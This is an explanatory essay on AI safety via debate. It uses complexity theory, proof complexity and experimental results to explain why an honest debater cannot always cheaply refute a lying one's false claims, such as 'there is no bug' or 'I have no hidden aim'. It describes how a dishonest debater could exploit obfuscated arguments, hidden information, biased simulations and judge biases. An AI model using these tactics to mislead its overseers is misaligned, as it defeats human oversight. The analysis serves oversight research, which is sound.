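# Claims an honest opponent cannot cheaply refute in AI debate

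## How AI debate works and what counts as refuting a claim

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check without help. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue opposite sides before a judge, who picks the winner from the transcript. The judge is a human or a weaker model standing in for one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while at OpenAI. Debate is one of several approaches to scalable oversight, which *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes as the problem of evaluating and steering a system that is more capable than its overseer and has far more resources.

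AI debate depends on one debater being able to expose the other's falsehoods, which is often easy. But an honest opponent may have no short piece of evidence to show the judge when the other debater falsely claims "there is no bug in this program", "this is the best plan", "I do not know the secret key" or "I have no hidden aim". The reasons differ from claim to claim, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

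### The game

In its simplest form the game runs as follows.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater won.
5. The game is zero-sum: one debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

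The judge also needs instructions, and Irving and colleagues suggest these can be as simple as rewarding whichever debater said the most useful true thing. Training uses self-play, the technique behind the strongest Go programs. A model repeatedly debates a copy of itself, and the training process reinforces whatever wins. After training, the system can state its answer without holding a debate because, if all has gone well, training has made true answers the ones that win.

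These rules don't require either debater to lie, but the game is easier to analyze if the honest debater always defends the true answer and the lying debater a false one. If the honest debater beats every possible liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a system trained to play optimally would end up honest.

All this depends on what the 2018 paper calls its central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper says that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. OpenAI added in its announcement, *AI safety via debate* (2018), that self-play is not guaranteed to reach optimal play or correct statements.

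The paper's evidence came from a toy version of debate about handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels. The debaters saw the whole picture, committed to two different digits, and took turns revealing pixels, which they could choose but not falsify. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels, while the honest debater won 88.9% of the time when the six pixels were chosen in debate. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

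The lies that succeeded clustered on the digits 8 and 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this is because the rules let debaters reveal only the white pixels of the pen stroke, while the natural way to show that a digit is not an 8 is to point to a black spot where an 8 would have white. If they are right, the liar did best when the rules kept its opponent from making the obvious refutation.

Even where the central claim holds, it applies only to the verdict. Holland and colleagues point out that a debater with a winning case usually has several true arguments and can choose among them for its own reasons. This is a separate problem from unrefuted lies. In their formal model, a debater keeps winning while its choices leak information about an unrelated matter, and the amount leaked can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

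### What makes a refutation short

A refutation of a claim is evidence that shows the claim to be false once the judge checks it. The judge can be modeled as a procedure H that takes a claim c and evidence w and either accepts w as a disproof of c or rejects it. H must never accept a disproof of a true claim. A refutation of c is any w that H accepts, and it is short if w is small enough to state in a debate and H can finish the check with the effort available. Whether a claim has a short refutation depends on the judge as well as the claim.

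Suppose the lying debater says that 8,051 is prime. The honest debater can refute this by giving the factors 83 and 97, which the judge can check with one multiplication.

A debater can also refute the claim that 8,051 is prime without naming a factor. By a theorem that Fermat stated in 1640, if p is prime and does not divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by p. So if 8,051 were prime, 2^8050 would leave remainder 1 when divided by 8,051. It leaves 2,274, so 8,051 is not prime, though the calculation doesn't show what divides it. The number 2^8050 has more than 2,400 digits, but the judge never has to write it down. The judge can keep only the remainder after each step and reach the answer in twelve squarings and eight doublings.

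The factor of a number this small is easy to find, since anyone who tries the primes in order reaches 83 at the twenty-third attempt. With large numbers, finding a factor can be far harder than calculating the remainder. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, there are numbers of around 400 decimal digits that nobody could expect to factor, even with all the computing equipment now available. The remainder calculation for a 400-digit number takes about 1,330 squarings, which an ordinary computer does in a moment. So a debater who faces a false "this number is prime" may be unable to produce a factor and still win easily by calculating the remainder. One false claim can have several refutations, some far easier to find than others, so the failure of the obvious search proves little about whether an easy one exists.

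A judge who can multiply but has never heard of Fermat's theorem can check 83 × 97 at once, but can't conclude anything from the remainder 2,274 until someone has argued for the theorem. The wording of the claim also matters. If the liar had said "8,051 has no factor below 85", the factor 83 would still refute it, but the remainder would not, because it shows only that some factor exists.

### Claims that something exists and claims that nothing does

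A universal claim is a claim that nothing of a certain kind exists. For example, "8,051 is prime" means that no number between 2 and 8,050 divides 8,051. "No input crashes this program" has the same form. A single counterexample refutes a universal claim. An existence claim, such as "some input crashes this program", is a claim that something of a certain kind exists. A single example proves it, but refuting a false one requires ruling out every candidate.

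Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, has names for this asymmetry. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the question's length. Theorists treat it as a rough stand-in for what is feasible. NP is the class of problems where every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check that quickly, however hard the certificate is to find. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, illustrates the gap between checking and finding with an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker: most people can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1,591, but few can say offhand what the prime factors of 1,591 are. coNP is the class of problems where every "no" has such a certificate.

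A problem in NP has the form "there exists a y such that R(x, y)", and a problem in coNP has the form "for all y, R(x, y)", where y is short and R is quick to check. So existence claims of this kind have short proofs when true, and universal claims have short refutations when false. Nobody has established whether false existence claims always have short refutations too. They would if NP and coNP were the same class. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists whether the two classes are equal as an open question and says they are widely believed to differ.

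Irving and colleagues carried these classes over to debate. They replaced the human judge with any quick (polynomial-time) procedure and gave the debaters unlimited computing power. A judge working alone can then settle the problems in P, and a judge who checks the evidence of a single system can settle those in NP. Each further turn adds another "for all" or "there exists" to what the judge can decide. If the number of turns can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can decide with memory bounded in the same way. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) still assumes two all-powerful debaters, and counts a protocol as correct only if the honest one can force the right outcome whatever the other does.

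Debaters who can search without limit settle both existence claims and universal claims in one move, because the side that says an object exists has to show it. Suppose Alice says that some input crashes a program, Bob says that none does, and the program runs quickly enough for the judge to test it. If such an input exists, Alice finds it and names it, and the judge sees the program crash. If none exists, the program doesn't crash on whatever input she names, and she loses. Bob doesn't need to say anything in either case. If Alice's claim is false, it may have no short refutation, but her failure to produce a crashing input is enough to refute it, because she would have found one if it existed.

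Alice's failure to name an input that crashes the program is conclusive only because she could search every input. If she can't, then either no such input exists or she didn't find it, and the judge still has to name a winner. If the judge counts her silence against her, a lying Bob can win by saying "no input crashes it" about a program with a well-hidden bug. If the judge counts it against Bob, a lying Alice can win by saying there is a bug without showing one. No rule prevents both of these false wins. This seems to me to be where the idealised results stop applying to debates between real systems, at least for single claims.

 

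Irving and colleagues wrote that a debater who is too strong may lie in ways the other cannot refute. Their answer was to run both debaters on the same trained network. This makes them equally strong, but they can still both be too weak to find the same bug, and one may know facts that the other doesn't.

### A single claim and a long argument

A longer argument gives an opponent more steps to challenge. In one protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyse, Alice writes out an entire computation as a circuit, with the value at every gate, and Bob names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. If Alice's final answer is false, at least one such gate must exist, and its address is a short refutation. For a circuit of about a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits, of which 20 give the gate's address and 3 give its two inputs and claimed output. The protocol can fail if Bob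 knows the answer is false but cannot find the faulty gate, in which case Alice's argument is called obfuscated.

The claim "No input crashes this program" has no steps for Bob to check for a mistake. To refute it, he has to find something the claim doesn't contain, in this case an input that crashes the program. For other claims of this kind, it could be a better plan or a key.

Debaters can sometimes turn a single claim into a long argument. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the primes among all numbers of up to n binary digits. If Alice's total is wrong, her count for the lower or the upper half of the range must also be wrong. Bob says which half is wrong, Alice splits it again, and after about n rounds they disagree over one number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. For n = 1,000, the debate is a manageable length. But Bob has to know the true counts to identify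 the wrong half, and the best method the paper cites for finding them takes about 2^500 steps, so no real debater could conduct this debate.

### Four ways a refutation can be missing

Sometimes no short refutation exists. Take a logical formula with 100 true-or-false variables, and the claim that some setting of them makes the formula true. If the claim is false, the direct way to show it is to check all 2^100 settings, more than 10^30 of them. Some formulas have shortcuts, but if NP and coNP differ, no system of checkable shortcuts covers every formula, and a more powerful honest debater can't help with the rest because there is no short refutation to find.

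In other cases a short refutation exists but nobody can find it. Suppose N is a 400-digit product of two primes, the smaller of which has 190 digits, and the liar claims that N has no prime factor with fewer than 195 digits. The 190-digit prime refutes this claim, and the judge could check it with one division. The remainder calculation shows only that N is not prime, which the liar can concede. True and false answers to questions about the size of a number's factors both have short certificates, because a full list of the prime factors settles the question, so the only difficulty is finding those factors.

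Suppose the liar made N by multiplying two primes it chose. Then only the liar has the refutation, and the liar has a reason to withhold it. The same problem arises with private information that involves no hard computation. Irving and colleagues remark that a debate over whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if nobody reveals the coin, and a liar who is the only one to have seen it will not reveal it voluntarily.

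Finally, no public fact may count as a refutation. If "I have no hidden aim" is false, it is unclear what the honest debater should look for, even with unlimited time and access to every record. An odd action might come from a hidden aim, a mistake or a misread instruction. For this claim, nobody has the procedure H from the definition above, a check that accepts some evidence against the claim and never rules against a debater who is telling the truth.

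Which of these cases a claim falls into depends partly on what people know. Before Fermat's little theorem, someone trying to refute a false claim that a very large number was prime could do little but search for a factor. The theorem gave them a refutation that anyone could compute.

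## False claims that no short argument can refute

Suppose a school wants to schedule its lessons in the rooms and hours it has, without sending any teacher or class to two places at once. No such timetable exists, but the lying debater says one does. The honest debater knows the claim is false and has had unlimited time to prepare, but it may still have no short refutation to show the judge, because refuting the claim means ruling out every possible arrangement.

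One sentence can be enough to show that a school timetable is impossible, for example if eleven lessons must all take place at nine on Monday and the school has ten rooms. Other timetables are impossible only because hundreds of rules conflict in combination, and there may be no short argument that shows this.

### Proof systems

A logical formula can express a timetable problem. Each variable stands for a statement such as "class 3B has French in room 12 at ten on Tuesday", and each of the school's rules becomes a condition on the variables. Some setting of the variables satisfies the formula exactly when a valid timetable exists. To refute the liar, the honest debater has to prove that the formula is unsatisfiable, meaning that no setting works.

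In the 1970s Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow defined such proofs broadly enough to cover almost any method a judge might use. Raz's *P ≠ NP, Propositional Proof Complexity, and Resolution Lower Bounds* gives the definition in terms of refutations. A refutation system is a polynomial-time procedure A that reads a formula f and a text z, and accepts some z if and only if f is unsatisfiable. This is the judge H described earlier, with the added requirement that every false claim has some disproof, however long.

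Cook and Reckhow proved that a system with short disproofs for all unsatisfiable formulas exists if and only if NP = coNP. "Short" here means no longer than some fixed power of the formula's length. *Algebraic Proof Complexity* (2016) states the theorem for formulas that are always true, which is equivalent because a formula is unsatisfiable exactly when its negation is always true. One direction of the proof is simple. If such a system existed, its disproofs would be short certificates of unsatisfiability, so unsatisfiability would be in NP. Every problem in coNP translates quickly into a question about unsatisfiability, so coNP would lie in NP. Swapping "yes" and "no" shows that NP would also lie in coNP. General timetabling is NP-complete, so formulas translate quickly into timetable problems, and the same limit applies to timetables.

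If NP and coNP differ, as most theorists expect, then every proof system has unsatisfiable formulas with no short disproof in that system. These formulas can differ between systems. For any one of them, adding its unsatisfiability as an axiom creates a system that disproves it in one line, but other formulas stay hard. So any fixed standard of proof leaves some false claims without a short disproof, but it doesn't follow that a particular false timetable claim has no short disproof that any judge could accept. The theorem also concerns only how disproof length grows as formulas get longer, so it gives no figure for a particular school.

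It is also unknown whether there is a best standard for a judge to adopt. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) lists the existence of an optimal proof system as an open question. Such a system is, roughly, one whose proofs are never much longer than those of any other system.

### Eleven pigeons and ten holes

Whether a false claim has a short refutation can depend heavily on the judge's standard. The clearest example is the obviously false claim that eleven pigeons can sit in ten holes with no two sharing. Counting refutes it in one line, since eleven is more than ten.

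Now suppose the judge accepts only proofs in resolution, a system that many automatic theorem provers build on. Its only rule derives "C or D" from "C or x" and "D or not x". For instance, "it is raining or windy" and "it is not raining or it is cold" together give "it is windy or cold". A refutation applies the rule repeatedly until it reaches an empty clause, which no setting of the variables can satisfy. The pigeon claim needs 110 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. Eleven clauses require every pigeon to be in some hole, and 550 more forbid any two pigeons from sharing one.

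Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution has no short refutations of such claims. For n + 1 pigeons and n holes, every resolution refutation has length at least 2^(cn), where c is a fixed positive number. The obvious refutation has length 2^n times a fixed power of n, so, as Raz remarks, it is almost the best possible. A computer can still write it out for ten holes, but each extra hole roughly doubles its length. Adding pigeons makes the claim more obviously false, but however many there are, a resolution refutation still needs at least about 2^(n^(1/3)) steps.

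Krajíček (2019), in *The Cook-Reckhow definition*, calls the pigeonhole statement the prime example of a statement that is hard to prove in weaker systems. It is easy to prove in stronger ones. In Frege systems, the ordinary textbook systems of propositional logic, the length of its proofs grows only as a fixed power of n, a result cited in *The complexity of propositional proofs* (2016).

An honest debater facing a judge who accepts only resolution proofs would therefore do better to argue that the judge should accept counting than to start on the resolution proof. The debater would have to convince the judge that counting never disproves a true claim, which is easy, though doing the same for an unfamiliar method could be hard.

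### A refutation of 200 terabytes

Researchers have met this problem in practice. Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if a² + b² = c², as 3, 4 and 5 do. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) showed that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be divided into two groups so that neither group contains a whole triple, but the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot.

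A computer can check a valid division of the first 7,824 numbers in a second. To show that none exists for 7,825, Heule and colleagues split the problem into a million cases and ran 800 processor cores for about two days. The resulting proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes an independent confirmation. The proof was regenerated at 175 terabytes and expanded into a more detailed format of 389 terabytes, and running a formally verified checker over all the cases took 2,608 days of computing time.

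Heule and colleagues also published a certificate of only 68 gigabytes, but it mainly records how to divide up the search. Regenerating the proof from it takes about 13,000 processor hours, and checking the proof takes another 16,000, which the compression does not reduce.

An honest debater could even explain to a judge in half a minute why the numbers up to 7,825 have no valid division. In every valid division of the numbers up to 7,824, 5,180 and 5,865 are in one group, and 625 and 7,800 are in the other. Since 5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825² and 625² + 7,800² = 7,825², the number 7,825 can't join either group. But proving that every valid division separates those four numbers this way takes a massive computation of its own.

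The claim "there is a valid division of the numbers up to 7,825" is false, but its only known refutation is enormous. Nobody has shown that a shorter one is impossible. Heule and colleagues ask whether a human-readable proof exists or whether their case-by-case proof is the best there is.

A liar could also exploit the size of the proof by claiming that no proof of the theorem exists. The proof is a counterexample to this universal claim, but it takes a roomful of disks to store, so it is not a short refutation.

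### Asking to see the timetable

The honest debater can respond to the liar by asking for the timetable, just as Alice had to name an input that crashes the program. Under this duty to exhibit, whoever asserts that something exists must show it or lose, so the judge never needs the long refutation. A liar who claims there is a valid division of the numbers up to 7,825 must produce one, and the honest debater can then point to a triple that lies in a single group. As in Alice's case, the rule is fair only to debaters who can find what they truthfully say exists.

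If a proof takes up 200 terabytes and the liar says that no proof exists, the honest debater has to produce it. Irving and colleagues propose letting a debater commit to an answer too large to show in full, then reveal small parts of it during the debate. The liar would have to name a faulty step for the judge to check, and a correct proof has none. This works only if somebody can store the proof, which rules out a proof with 2^100 steps.

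For some claims, the debaters have no object to show the judge. Claims about counts are a mild case. If exactly three timetables exist and the liar says there are two, the honest debater can show three. If the liar says there are four, the judge can ask to see them. But if there are about 10^20 timetables, the list is too long for a debate. The debaters can instead split the total in half repeatedly, as with the primes, but then the honest debater has to know the subtotals.

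Claims about probability are even harder to refute. Suppose the debaters disagree about how likely a flood is, and one of them presents a simulated year of weather as typical. Irving and colleagues note that a dishonest debater could choose the random element at each step so that every step looks plausible but the overall outcome is very improbable. This is easy to catch with coin tosses, because anyone who counts the heads will notice a hundred in a row. The honest debater can look for a similar total in the weather, some quantity that drifts in a way chance would not produce, but Irving and colleagues doubt that one exists in general. It could instead show an equally plausible simulated year that ends differently, but a dishonest debater could do the same to discredit a fair sample.

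Fixing the random numbers in advance makes the simulation repeatable, and the probability can then be found by counting the random seeds that end in a flood. Irving and colleagues think that real systems probably could not learn to play this game, especially where small changes have large effects. They left the design of a natural protocol open. For arguments that combine many weak pieces of evidence, they suggest that debaters state their confidence in each piece. An opponent could then attack a weak piece only if the debater had overstated their confidence in it. They add that this needs experiments, since people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

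A strict rule that debaters must exhibit whatever they claim exists can also make an honest debater lose. The remainder calculation based on Fermat's theorem proves that a 400-digit number has a factor even when nobody can name one, so a debater who correctly claimed that the number has a factor would have nothing to exhibit. Similarly, a short argument by John Nash shows that the first player can always win the board game Hex, though on large boards nobody knows how.

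The natural fix is for the judge to accept a proof that the object exists in place of the object itself. This doesn't help a liar if the judge's standard of proof is sound, because a false existence claim then has no proof that meets it. But the judge now has to assess proofs, and whether a proof counts as short again depends on the proof system.

### Proving that no solution exists by answering questions

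The Cook–Reckhow theorem applies to written proofs, which a judge reads and accepts or rejects with no chance of error. In an interactive proof, a weak checker instead asks a powerful prover a series of random questions, and has a tiny chance of accepting a false claim. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that the problems with such proofs are exactly those in PSPACE (IP = PSPACE), which include showing that a formula has no solution.

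The method first turns the formula into a polynomial. *Making IP = PSPACE Practical* (Couillard, Czerner and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard translation, in which true becomes 1, false becomes 0, "not x" becomes 1 − x, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. The polynomial equals 1 on every setting of the variables that satisfies the formula and 0 on every other setting. Adding up its values over all settings gives the number of solutions, so "no solution exists" becomes "the sum is 0". Everyone calculates with remainders after division by a prime larger than the number of settings, so a nonzero count cannot leave a remainder of 0.

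Take the formula "x and y", which has one solution, and a dishonest prover who says it has none. The polynomial is xy.

1. The checker asks for the sum over y = 0 and y = 1, with x left open. The true answer is x, whose values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 1. The prover has claimed a total of 0, so it must send something else. Suppose it sends the constant 0.
2. The checker picks a random value for x, say 5. The prover now has to defend the claim that 5·0 + 5·1 is 0.
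3. The checker asks for the polynomial with x = 5 and y left open. The true answer is 5y. The prover again needs a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 0, and again sends the constant 0.
4. The checker picks a random value for y, say 7, and works out xy for itself. It gets 35, while the prover's polynomial gives 0, so the checker rejects the claim.

The prover avoids detection only if its false polynomial agrees with the true one at a randomly chosen value. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so with a large prime the chance is negligible. A prover whose claim is true sends the true polynomials and always passes. With 100 variables, the checker asks 100 questions and does one evaluation at the end, while a search would try 2^100 settings.

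The checker saves time in practice. On the largest version of a domino game that Couillard and colleagues tested, their checker took about a second, with a chance of error below one in a billion. A conventional checker took over 5,000 seconds, though it was written in a slow programming language. *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (Czerner, Esparza and colleagues, 2024) describes a version built around an early form of resolution. On the 79 formulas it could solve, this version cut total checking time by a factor of about ten thousand.

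This method requires much more computation from the prover. Czerner and colleagues estimate that a prover following the textbook version could handle formulas with at most 33 variables in twenty minutes. Their own prover handled more than 50, but a modern solver producing conventional proofs was about 100,000 times faster. The Pythagorean formula has 3,745 variables even after simplification.

### When the judge is a human

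Irving has stressed a more basic difficulty for debate. In step 4 the checker evaluated the formula at x = 5, which is not a truth value. It could do this because it had the formula and could rewrite it as a polynomial. But nobody has a formula for a timetable condition such as "the head teacher would find this acceptable". The head teacher can look at an actual timetable and answer yes or no, but cannot answer for one in which the statement "class 3B has French" has the value 5.

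Complexity theorists model such a judge as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. A result relativises if it still holds when every party can consult the same oracle. IP = PSPACE does not relativise, because with a random oracle, interactive proofs with a single prover no longer cover all of PSPACE. Irving suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a result about interactive proof must relativise to be relevant to AI safety, because humans look like oracles to the people designing the protocol. The rule has less force where the checker is a program whose code everyone can read, so a school with only written rules could use interactive proof.

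With two competing debaters, the judge can again decide every problem in PSPACE, without any polynomials. In the alternating game described earlier, one debater picks a value for each "there exists", the other picks a value for each "for all", and the judge checks the condition only at the values they picked. Those are ordinary values, so the condition can include a human opinion. For the timetable, the game lasts one move. The debater who says that an acceptable timetable exists presents one, and the head teacher decides whether it is acceptable.

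This is another case of the duty to exhibit, which rests on a stronger assumption than interactive proof does. The judge can conclude that no timetable exists only if the other side wanted to win and could have found a timetable if there were one. The checker in an interactive proof can trust a completed proof whatever the prover's motives or abilities.

### Refutations the judge cannot follow

A short refutation can still be useless to the judge. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says the proof is wrong and that its first mistake is Lemma 23.8, on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem and a definition, but the judge doesn't know what most of the words mean.

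The debaters keep narrowing the dispute until a single inference remains. Irving and colleagues give an example from category theory that has this form: this thing is the L of an F, there is only one F, and each F has only one L, so there is only one such thing. A judge who has no idea what an L or an F is can still see that the conclusion follows. If Alice accepts the premises and rejects the conclusion, she loses. She can't dispute an earlier line instead, because she has said that this is the first mistake.

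The judge has checked the form of the step and trusted the premises, which is safe only if at least one debater would object to a false premise. Irving and colleagues expected readers to feel uneasy about this procedure, and asked whether people are good at checking logic when they don't understand the words. They also worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion.

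Recent evidence suggests judges can go wrong with far easier material. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one AI-written debate about a detective story. One debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: anchoring the judge on an early impression, arguing fallaciously, adding jargon, or padding its case. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

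Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, and they told the debaters which tricks to use. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of selected manipulation, not how often trained debaters would use it. Speaking order mattered more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. If the two groups were of similar size, judges were right about 52% of the time overall, barely better than chance, though Liu and colleagues had chosen the suspect whom readers of each story found most suspicious to be the innocent one.

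For Lemma 23.8, the most relevant of the four tricks is jargon that adds no reasoning. It moved verdicts by an estimated 7.2 points, but the confidence interval runs from −3.9 to 17.8, so it is unclear whether jargon alone had any effect. None of the four tricks had a statistically significant effect on its own. Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others who explained their verdicts. Focusing on such evidence may help, or better judges may just be more likely to do it. In a proof full of unfamiliar terms, a judge would first have to recognise what the evidence is.

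## Claims that no bug, flaw or counterexample exists

A false claim that a timetable exists may have no short refutation, but a false claim that no input crashes a program always has one if the program runs quickly. The judge can run the program on an input that crashes it. However, the honest debater has to find that input first, which may take years, while the lying debater can say "there is no bug" without doing any work. This makes lying easier than refuting the lie, and debate depends on it being harder.

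### What a billion clean tests show

Suppose a program reads a 40-bit number, so it has 2^40 possible inputs (about 1.1 trillion), and exactly one of them crashes it. A billion random tests have about a 0.09% chance (10^9/2^40) of finding that input. Trying every input is certain to find it and takes about 13 days at a million tests a second. If the program reads a 64-bit number instead, the same search takes nearly 600,000 years, but a judge who is given the crashing input can still check it by running the program once.

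Suppose a billion random tests all pass, and the lying debater offers this as evidence. If the program failed on a fraction p of its inputs, the probability of a billion passes in a row would be (1 − p)^(10^9), which falls to 5% when p is about 3 in a billion. So the judge can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in a billion, but not that it is zero. A program with one bad input in 2^40 has a failure rate more than 3,000 times lower than this bound, and would almost always pass all billion tests.

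How much this matters depends on who chooses the inputs. If inputs arrive at random, a failure rate below 3 in a billion may be good enough, and the debaters could argue about the rate instead. But an attacker who knows the one bad input will choose it, however low the failure rate is.

The honest debater can also read the code. If one line stops the program whenever the input equals 733,019,552,117, any careful reader will find the bug. Other bugs are harder to find because they come from the way distant parts of a program interact, and a liar who wrote the program can use cryptography to hide one.

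### Debates that an honest debater can afford to win

A debater with unlimited computing power can search as much as it needs to. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras instead require the honest debater to win with limited computing power, even against a liar with no limit. They consider a task of T steps, some of which need human judgement. The simplest version of their debate works like the circuit debate described earlier. Alice writes out every step, Bob names one that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step, asking a person at most one question.

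The honest debater needs only slightly more computation than the task itself, and the number of questions people must answer stays the same however large T is. The debate is "doubly efficient" because both the honest debater and the judge are efficient.

Alice could use this debate to defend "no input crashes this program" by running the program on all 2^40 inputs and recording the results. If one input does crash it and she falsifies that result, Bob generally has to run the tests himself to find the false line, even though the debate saves the judge nearly all of that work. With 64-bit inputs, neither debater could complete the record.

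Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover problems where one debater proposes a solution and the judge has to decide whether it works. For example, a debater might claim that some input crashes a program and propose that input as the solution. They prove that the honest debater can win efficiently if it already has the solution. This protects the judge from false reports of a bug, but it doesn't help an honest debater who needs to refute a false claim that no bug exists and hasn't found one yet.

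People may also disagree about what counts as a flaw. In one of the paper's examples, Alice reviews studies of caffeine and learning and must exclude any with a clear methodological flaw. She states the probability that a person would see a flaw in a given study, say 3/4. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people and compares their answers with her figure. In this model the truth is whatever people would say, so a flaw that nobody would notice doesn't count. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how to handle questions that people get wrong.

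Their guarantee for uncertain judgements is also weak for claims that nothing is wrong anywhere. The number of questions put to people grows with K², where K measures how far small errors in the individual judgements can shift the final answer. An average has a small K because the errors largely cancel. For the claim that none of T steps contains a flaw, K is about T, because if each judgement has a small chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a chance of about Tε of being wrong. The guarantee then allows for around T² questions, although asking about every step would take only T.

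### RSA-2048 and arguments with a flaw that nobody can locate

A liar can also defend a false claim with a long argument whose faulty step neither debater can find. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that this happened in their experiments with human debaters and judges. They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes that no one can factor by known methods.

The liar says that RSA-2048 has no prime factors apart from itself. It picks a number X of a suitable size and argues that there is no such factor below X and none above it. The honest debater can run a quick test that shows RSA-2048 is not prime, so it knows that at least one of these claims is false, but it can't tell which. If it could always tell, it could keep halving the range and find the smaller factor after about a thousand answers.

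The honest debater can offer its own argument, made up of the quick test's result and a proof that the test works. The liar can then reply that some step of the proof is wrong, but that it doesn't know which. The judge then has two long arguments, and each debater says the other's contains a mistake. Spot checks barely help, because every step of the honest argument and almost every step of the liar's will pass.

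Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that factoring is hard and checking the proof is easy, so failing to find a mistake in the proof counts for much more than failing to find one in an argument that depends on factoring. But they found no such way to tell honest from dishonest arguments about the physics questions in their experiments. An expert may also be justified in being 90% confident in an answer without being able to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

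If a dishonest debater splits the claim "RSA-2048 has no prime factors" into claims about separate ranges of numbers, the lie is no easier for the honest debater to refute, because finding the range where the claim is false is as hard as finding a factor.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the honest debater has limited computing power, people can essentially trust only what that power is enough to verify. In complexity theory, debaters with unlimited computing power can settle every problem in NEXP, including some with exponentially long solutions, if the rules allow cross-examination. Cross-examination means questioning a copy of a debater that hasn't seen the later part of the debate. If the debaters are limited to polynomial-time computation (P), the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, the class of problems where a single message can convince a fast checker that may use randomness.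 An input that crashes a program can serve as such a message only if somebody has found it.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the faulty step

Prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, removes the need to locate the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which Alice splits her claim into parts and Bob only estimates how likely each part is to be true. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this on smaller and smaller parts until a person can judge one directly. Alice benefits from an error in Bob's estimates only if she correctly names its direction.

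Suppose Alice splits a false claim into 100 parts, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which one. Bob gives each part a 1% chance of being false. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point and she gains little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find estimates whose errors Alice can't exploit on average. He needs only modest computing power compared with hers if she splits claims into a few parts at a time and he can tolerate small errors.

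An honest Alice may not be able to win, because the guarantee for her requires a stable argument, one in which small changes in the probabilities of the parts can't greatly change the conclusion. If each part has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion can have at most a chance ρε of changing, and the guarantee is useful only when ρ is small. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug support it, the claim that most of them do has ρ = 4, however many studies there are.

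"No input crashes this program" is unstable when Alice splits it by input, since one bad input in any part makes the whole claim false. With q parts, ρ is q. If the program takes 40-bit inputs, Alice can halve the range 40 times, and her guaranteed payoff for telling the truth under the theorem is then only 1/2^41. To keep a lying Alice's extra gain below that amount, the theorem's bound on Bob's computation is at least about 2^82 steps, whereas testing every input takes 2^40 runs of the program. These are only bounds, and Bob might do better in practice, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that. Alice may find a stable argument if the program's structure supports many overlapping reasons to trust it, such as a broad set of tests, but the claim about every input doesn't supply one by itself.

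Suppose half of all programs like this one have a bug, and neither debater can tell whether this one does. Bob says the chance of a bug is 50%, and Alice can expect about the same reward whichever answer she gives. A liar no longer has an advantage, but the judge still doesn't know whether there is a bug.

### Using a program to find its own mistakes

The honest debater can avoid most of the search for a counterexample when the liar presents a fast program and claims that it always correctly decides whether a formula is satisfiable, or whether a school's rules allow a timetable. If P and NP differ, as most theorists expect, every claim of this kind is false. In *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case, Then It Is Easy*, Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma (2007; conference version 2005) show how to use a failing program's own code to produce at most three formulas, at least one of which the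 program gets wrong.

The method begins by looking for contradictions in the program's answers. If the program outputs that a school can have a timetable, the honest debater asks whether one exists with class 3B in French at ten on Tuesday, and whether one exists without that lesson at that time. If both answers are no, at least one of the program's three answers is wrong. If either answer is yes, the debater keeps that detail fixed and asks about another. This continues until the program's answers contradict each other or give a complete timetable that the judge can check.

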